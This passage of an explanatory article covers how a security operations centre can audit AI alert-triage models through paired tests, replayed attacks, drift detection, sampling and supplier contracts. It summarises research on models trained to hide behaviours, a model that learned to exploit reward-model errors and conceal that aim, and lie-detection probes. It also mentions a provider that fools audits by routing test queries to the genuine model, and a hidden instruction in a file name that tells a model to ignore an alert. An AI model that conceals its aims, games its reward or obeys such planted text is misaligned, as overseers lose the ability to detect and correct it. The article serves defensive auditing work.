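That is a good answer for a hiring tool, but historical data are less informative about an attacker, who can choose an input unlike any of them. A SOC that runs the chain itself also has to know where a fault lies, and running the chain helps with this. A team that buys three closed models from three suppliers can query each one and record what passes between them. It can't do this if one supplier sells the whole chain as a single product.

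*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) considers query access the minimum any auditor needs, though it isn't always enough. Querying a system shows how it actually behaves, whereas a document may describe something the installed version doesn't do. A security team can also reuse the same test on the next model.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much deeper access to a model helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, number of queries and access to the audited model's internals. One task was to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped much more on this task than access to the internals, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs. A SOC's error rates are also a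 property of the outputs, so another thousand test cases would probably improve its estimates more than access to the weights would.

Another task was to detect when a developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor that received only the yes-or-no predictions did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. The researchers had chosen plausible false answers, so the auditor couldn't identify them from the answers alone. The classifiers were small, with five inputs each, but a SOC would face the same problem if its supplier tampered with the model's answers.

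### Changing one fact

In a paired test, the team copies a real alert, changes one fact and sends both versions to the model. If the verdicts differ, either the fact or chance is responsible. Some changes should affect the verdict and others shouldn't:

| Change to the payroll alert | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The calendar shows a trip to Lisbon this week | Less suspicion |
| The files went to an unknown address, not the company's backup server | More suspicion |
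| The clerk has a different surname | No change |
| The laptop is called "test-07", not "payroll-07", but has the same owner and files | No change |

A language model can return different verdicts on the same alert, so a single pair proves little. Suppose the team renames the laptop in 200 alerts. The verdict stays the same in 178 pairs, changes from "escalate" to "close" in 18, and changes the other way in 4. If the name made no difference, each of the 22 changes would be equally likely to go either way. The chance of a split at least this uneven would be

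2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + C(22,2) + C(22,3) + C(22,4)] / 2²² ≈ 0.4%

where C(22,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 22 pairs. The name almost certainly matters, and the team should find out why a laptop that sounds unimportant gets less attention.

The changed alert must also be consistent with the other data the agent uses. If the team renames the laptop in the alert but not in the logs the agent searches, the team is testing how the agent handles a contradiction. Paired tests also cover only the facts that someone thought to change.

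### Replaying known attacks

A team can keep a set of attacks with known answers and test the system on them every week and after every change. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, built a public set of this kind with 135 alerts to triage and 25 incidents to investigate, at the level of a junior analyst. The incidents came from training websites, so a language model might have learned the published solutions. To reduce this risk, the researchers reworded the descriptions, removed company and user names, and gave files neutral names ("steal.pcap" became "capture.pcap"). They also removed assumptions from the questions. "Which address carried out the port scan?" reveals that there was a scan, so they first asked whether there was evidence of one. As a further check, they tested the models on incidents published after the models' training ended.

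A SOC's own past incidents are less likely to be in the training data, unless the supplier trains on its customers' alerts. The team should still rename telltale files, since language models seem to give unusual names too much weight.

Running stored alerts through the triage model tests only that model. To test the whole chain, including the detectors and hand-overs, someone has to carry out a harmless imitation of the attack on the network. The SOC needs both kinds of test, because only a test of the whole chain would reveal an attack lost in a hand-over, as when the identity model's threshold turned a score of 0.6 into zero, but tests of individual stages would help find the cause.

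Ndichu and colleagues recommend testing an alert filter on alerts newer than those it learned from, and reporting how its performance changes over time. For language models, they recommend, among other checks, testing resistance to planted instructions and auditing which tools the model may use.

### Running the model beside the analysts

Before allowing a model to close or escalate alerts, the team can let it run silently. The model receives live alerts and records its verdicts, while analysts decide as before without seeing those verdicts. This shows how the model handles the organisation's current data at the real rate of attacks, without its mistakes doing any harm. Within a few weeks, the team can learn a lot about false alarms, missing data and delays.

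A security team may see too few attacks to measure precisely how often a model misses them. At the 0.01% attack rate that Ndichu and colleagues cite, a SOC with 100,000 alerts a month has only about ten attack alerts.

Analysts' verdicts can also be wrong. The team should investigate some of the alerts on which the model and the analyst agree, because checking only the disagreements would miss any attack that both dismissed. Once the model is allowed to act, the team can still give analysts a small random share of alerts without the model's verdict, to keep an independent comparison.

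### Noticing that the model has changed

A supplier can replace a model without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that these updates prevent investigators from reproducing earlier results, and that investigators have no established way to verify which version produced a given output.

A security team can detect changes to a model by regularly sending it the same test set, such as 400 alerts every week with the same settings. If the model is deterministic and returns a score, a single different score shows that something has changed. For a language model, the team first has to measure how much the verdicts vary between identical runs. If repeated runs on the same day differ on about 8 of the 400 alerts, and next week's run differs from them on 30, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

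The team should count changed verdicts as well as errors. If the new version corrects 15 mistakes and makes 15 new ones, its accuracy stays the same, but 30 verdicts change. The test doesn't show whether the changes came from the model, its instructions, a filter or one of the SOC's own data sources.

Researchers have developed more sensitive tests for whether a service secretly runs a cheaper language model than the one it claims to run. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. In tests on 16 services, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the harder case in which only some requests go to another model. It can detect a substitution of 10% of the traffic using a few hundred requests, which cost a few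 cents. It also stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 tested services that ran the model they claimed.

These methods compare the suspect service with a reference. *KBF* uses the official service, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a model to which the auditor has full access. A SOC whose supplier keeps the model's identity secret has neither, so it can only compare the product's current answers with its earlier ones.

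A dishonest provider might also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The rank-based test therefore uses questions that look like ordinary traffic. A SOC can do this easily by mixing its test cases, which are real alerts, into the normal queue. It should replace a few test cases each month and keep the rest long enough to compare results from month to month.

### Sampling the dismissed alerts

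With logs, a team can check the model's real decisions as well as its answers to tests. Suppose the model dismisses 100,000 alerts in a month, and experts investigate 300 of them, chosen at random, without finding an attack. If a share q of all the dismissals were wrong, the chance of such a result would be

(1 − q)³⁰⁰

For q = 1%, this is about 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the dismissals were wrong. If a team checks n alerts and finds no mistakes, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. With 100,000 dismissals a month, the team could still be missing up to about 1,000 attack alerts a month.

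Cen and Alur compare the starting assumption of a statistical test to a legal presumption, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. In this calculation, the team presumes that at least 1% of the dismissals are wrong and must use the sample to overturn that presumption. If the team instead presumed that the model was safe, it could check ten alerts, find no errors and keep its presumption.

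The share of dismissals that are wrong also differs from the miss rate, which is the share of attacks that the model dismisses. Suppose only ten of the month's alerts come from attacks, and the model dismisses all ten. Its miss rate is 100%, but only 0.01% of its dismissals are wrong. A random sample of 300 dismissals would contain no attack about 97% of the time, so the team could hardly distinguish this useless model from a perfect one. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten, the team would have to investigate about 26,000 alerts, which would take 6,500 hours at 15 minutes each.

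Reviewers also miss attacks. In Bono's trial, analysts without the agent recognised only 83% of a subset of the phishing emails. At that rate, the limit after 300 reviews that find no attacks would rise from about 1% to 1.2%.

To find rare attacks, a security team therefore also needs targeted samples. Tsegai and colleagues found that triage agents often dismissed attacks after searches that returned nothing. Suppose 2,000 of the month's dismissals followed such searches, and six of the ten missed attacks are among them. A random sample of 300 from those 2,000 would have a 62% chance of including at least one missed attack, compared with 3% for 300 drawn from all the dismissals. Other groups worth checking are alerts about the most important machines, alerts that scored just below a threshold, kinds of alert that are new to the model, and any alert dismissed on a machine shortly before a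 confirmed break-in.

A targeted sample finds only the kinds of mistake the team expects, and its results don't apply to the remaining dismissals. The team could spend most of its time on targeted samples and review a smaller random sample to look for mistakes it didn't expect.

The team can measure the miss rate better with known attacks than with either sample, because it knows how many attacks there were. If the model catches all 150 known attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the model's miss rate is below 2%, the level teams typically tolerate in production filters. This holds only for attacks like those tested.

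### What logs can't settle

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the limits of logs with an invented case. A financial firm's AI assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product and then triggers an unauthorised payment. The firm has the prompts, the retrieved documents and the tool records, so it can look for a corrupted document or a planted instruction and rerun the parts it controls. It can't examine the model for signs of poisoned training data, but the provider can. A regulator with only the outputs has to infer the cause from the assistant's behaviour, with less confidence than the firm or the provider.

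A SOC investigating a wrongly closed alert would be in the firm's position. If it finds an instruction to ignore the alert hidden in a file name, it has a likely cause and can test it by removing the text. If every input looks normal and the model still closes the alert, the fault may be in the model, and only someone with deeper access can investigate further.

### Reading a model's internal activity

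Open weights may be most useful because the team can keep a copy. Nobody can then change the model unannounced, and an investigator can rerun the exact version that made a decision. With the weights, the team can also use the gradient methods that Warnecke and colleagues tested on malware detectors. According to Casper and colleagues, having the weights makes it easier to find inputs that fool a model, because gradients show which changes to try.

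Other methods try to work out what the numbers inside a language model represent. While it processes a token, the model holds several thousand numbers, few of which stand for anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list of numbers, h, as a sum of simpler parts:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a pattern the autoencoder has learned, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current text, and b is a constant. Training pushes most f values to zero, so only a few patterns, called features, are active at once. Researchers look at the texts in which a feature is most active and give it a name, such as "login from abroad". The name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

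Circuit tracing estimates how features activate one another between the input and the answer. In principle, it could show that an old "severity: low" label contributed to a triage agent's decision to close an alert, even if the written rationale didn't mention the label.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools like sparse autoencoders help auditors. Their benchmark is unrelated to the set of attack logs with the same name. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One such behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right.

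| What the auditing agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| The same, plus a tool that alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| The same, plus a helper that writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| The same, plus a helper that writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall. With one model that was hostile to AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, but each of the two tools in the table, which don't use the model's internals, raised them to 15. The benefit of tools was limited partly because the agent ignored useful ones or followed false leads from them, so a more capable agent might benefit more. On the hardest models to audit, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

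The best tools in this test count as black-box, but their user must be able to write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format. Buyers of a finished triage product usually can't do either.

Goyal and colleagues tested a simpler approach on four open language models. They trained a small network, called a probe, to detect lies from the model's text and internal activity, and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only the text scored 0.90 on average after training on 3,000 conversations. A probe that was also given one internal layer scored 0.92 after training on only 100. But probes with full access that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A SOC that trained a probe on one kind of bad dismissal shouldn't expect it to recognise other kinds.

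None of these experiments involved a security decision. The models were chatbots with planted behaviours or lies that the researchers had already labelled, whereas a triage agent that closes the wrong alert may have no hidden aim. For now, a SOC with open weights would probably gain more from running many tests on a fixed copy of the model.

### What training data added to an audit

The clearest comparison of access levels comes from an audit game that Anthropic ran, described in 2025 by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It worked as follows:

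1. One group trained a language model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The documents listed 52 mistakes that these programs supposedly make, such as preferring recipes with chocolate.
2. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of the mistakes. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general aim of pleasing the scorer.
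3. Further training taught it to conceal this aim.
4. Four teams who knew none of this had about three days to find out what was wrong.

| Team | Access | Found the aim | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | yes | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | yes | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | no | more than 70 |

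Access to the training data probably mattered more than access to the weights. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the texts they received. Team 3 didn't use the weights. It made the model continue a fake private note, noticed that reward models kept coming up, and searched the data, though a coincidence of names in the data had led it to the same documents slightly earlier. Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, but Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced it.

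Team 4 could have succeeded in principle, because the model described the mistakes in detail when somebody asked about the invented study that listed them. But the team didn't know what to ask. Only one team had this level of access, which is too few to estimate how often query access fails.

The game may also make training data look more useful than it usually is, since the documents stated the problem in plain words. If a security model learned from 500 alerts that wrongly describe a payroll laptop as a test computer, no document would explain the mistake, and an auditor would have to notice a pattern in the labels. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) releases a copy of the model so that others can try their methods on it.

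A supplier can allow such an audit without handing over its model. Casper and colleagues suggest running the auditors' analyses on the supplier's computers or inviting the auditors to a secure site. How much the auditors can learn depends on the terms of access. According to Goyal and colleagues, outside investigators who examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices were limited to seven agreed questions, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

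### What to demand from a supplier

Few SOCs will get the weights or training data of a product they buy. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that even specialist auditors of the most advanced models often have only query access, at the developer's discretion. A SOC therefore has to arrange access to the information it needs before it signs the contract.

A security team should ask the supplier to document every model in the product, including those from other companies. The documentation should describe the data the models were trained on, including the period and the kinds of network it covers. The supplier's own test results are useful even if they are flattering, because the buyer can see from them what hasn't been tested.

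The buyer also needs results on its own data. It can give the supplier a set of recorded alerts without the correct answers, then score the product's verdicts. The test report should state how many attacks the set contained, since "no missed attacks" means little if there were only five. If the product can return the probability behind each verdict, the buyer should ask for that too, because a drop from 95% to 60% is a warning even when the verdict stays the same.

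Another condition is that the supplier gives advance notice of any change to the models, instructions or thresholds, and keeps the old version available until the new one has passed the buyer's tests. Each answer should carry a version number. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, a 2024 guide by the US National Security Agency, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, advises organisations to evaluate a new model version fully before putting it into use. A buyer can't follow this advice if the supplier changes the model without notice. NIST's AI RMF 1.0 also calls for regular monitoring of models from other companies, and for assessments that involve people who didn't develop the system. But the framework is voluntary, so a buyer who wants these measures has to write them into the contract.

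Finally, the buyer needs access to logs that it can export and keep after the contract ends. The logs should include the product's inputs, searches and verdicts, and what its models pass to one another. If the supplier refuses, the SOC can place its own software between the product and the SIEM to record everything that passes between them. That record would show which searches the product ran and what came back, but not what the models passed to one another.
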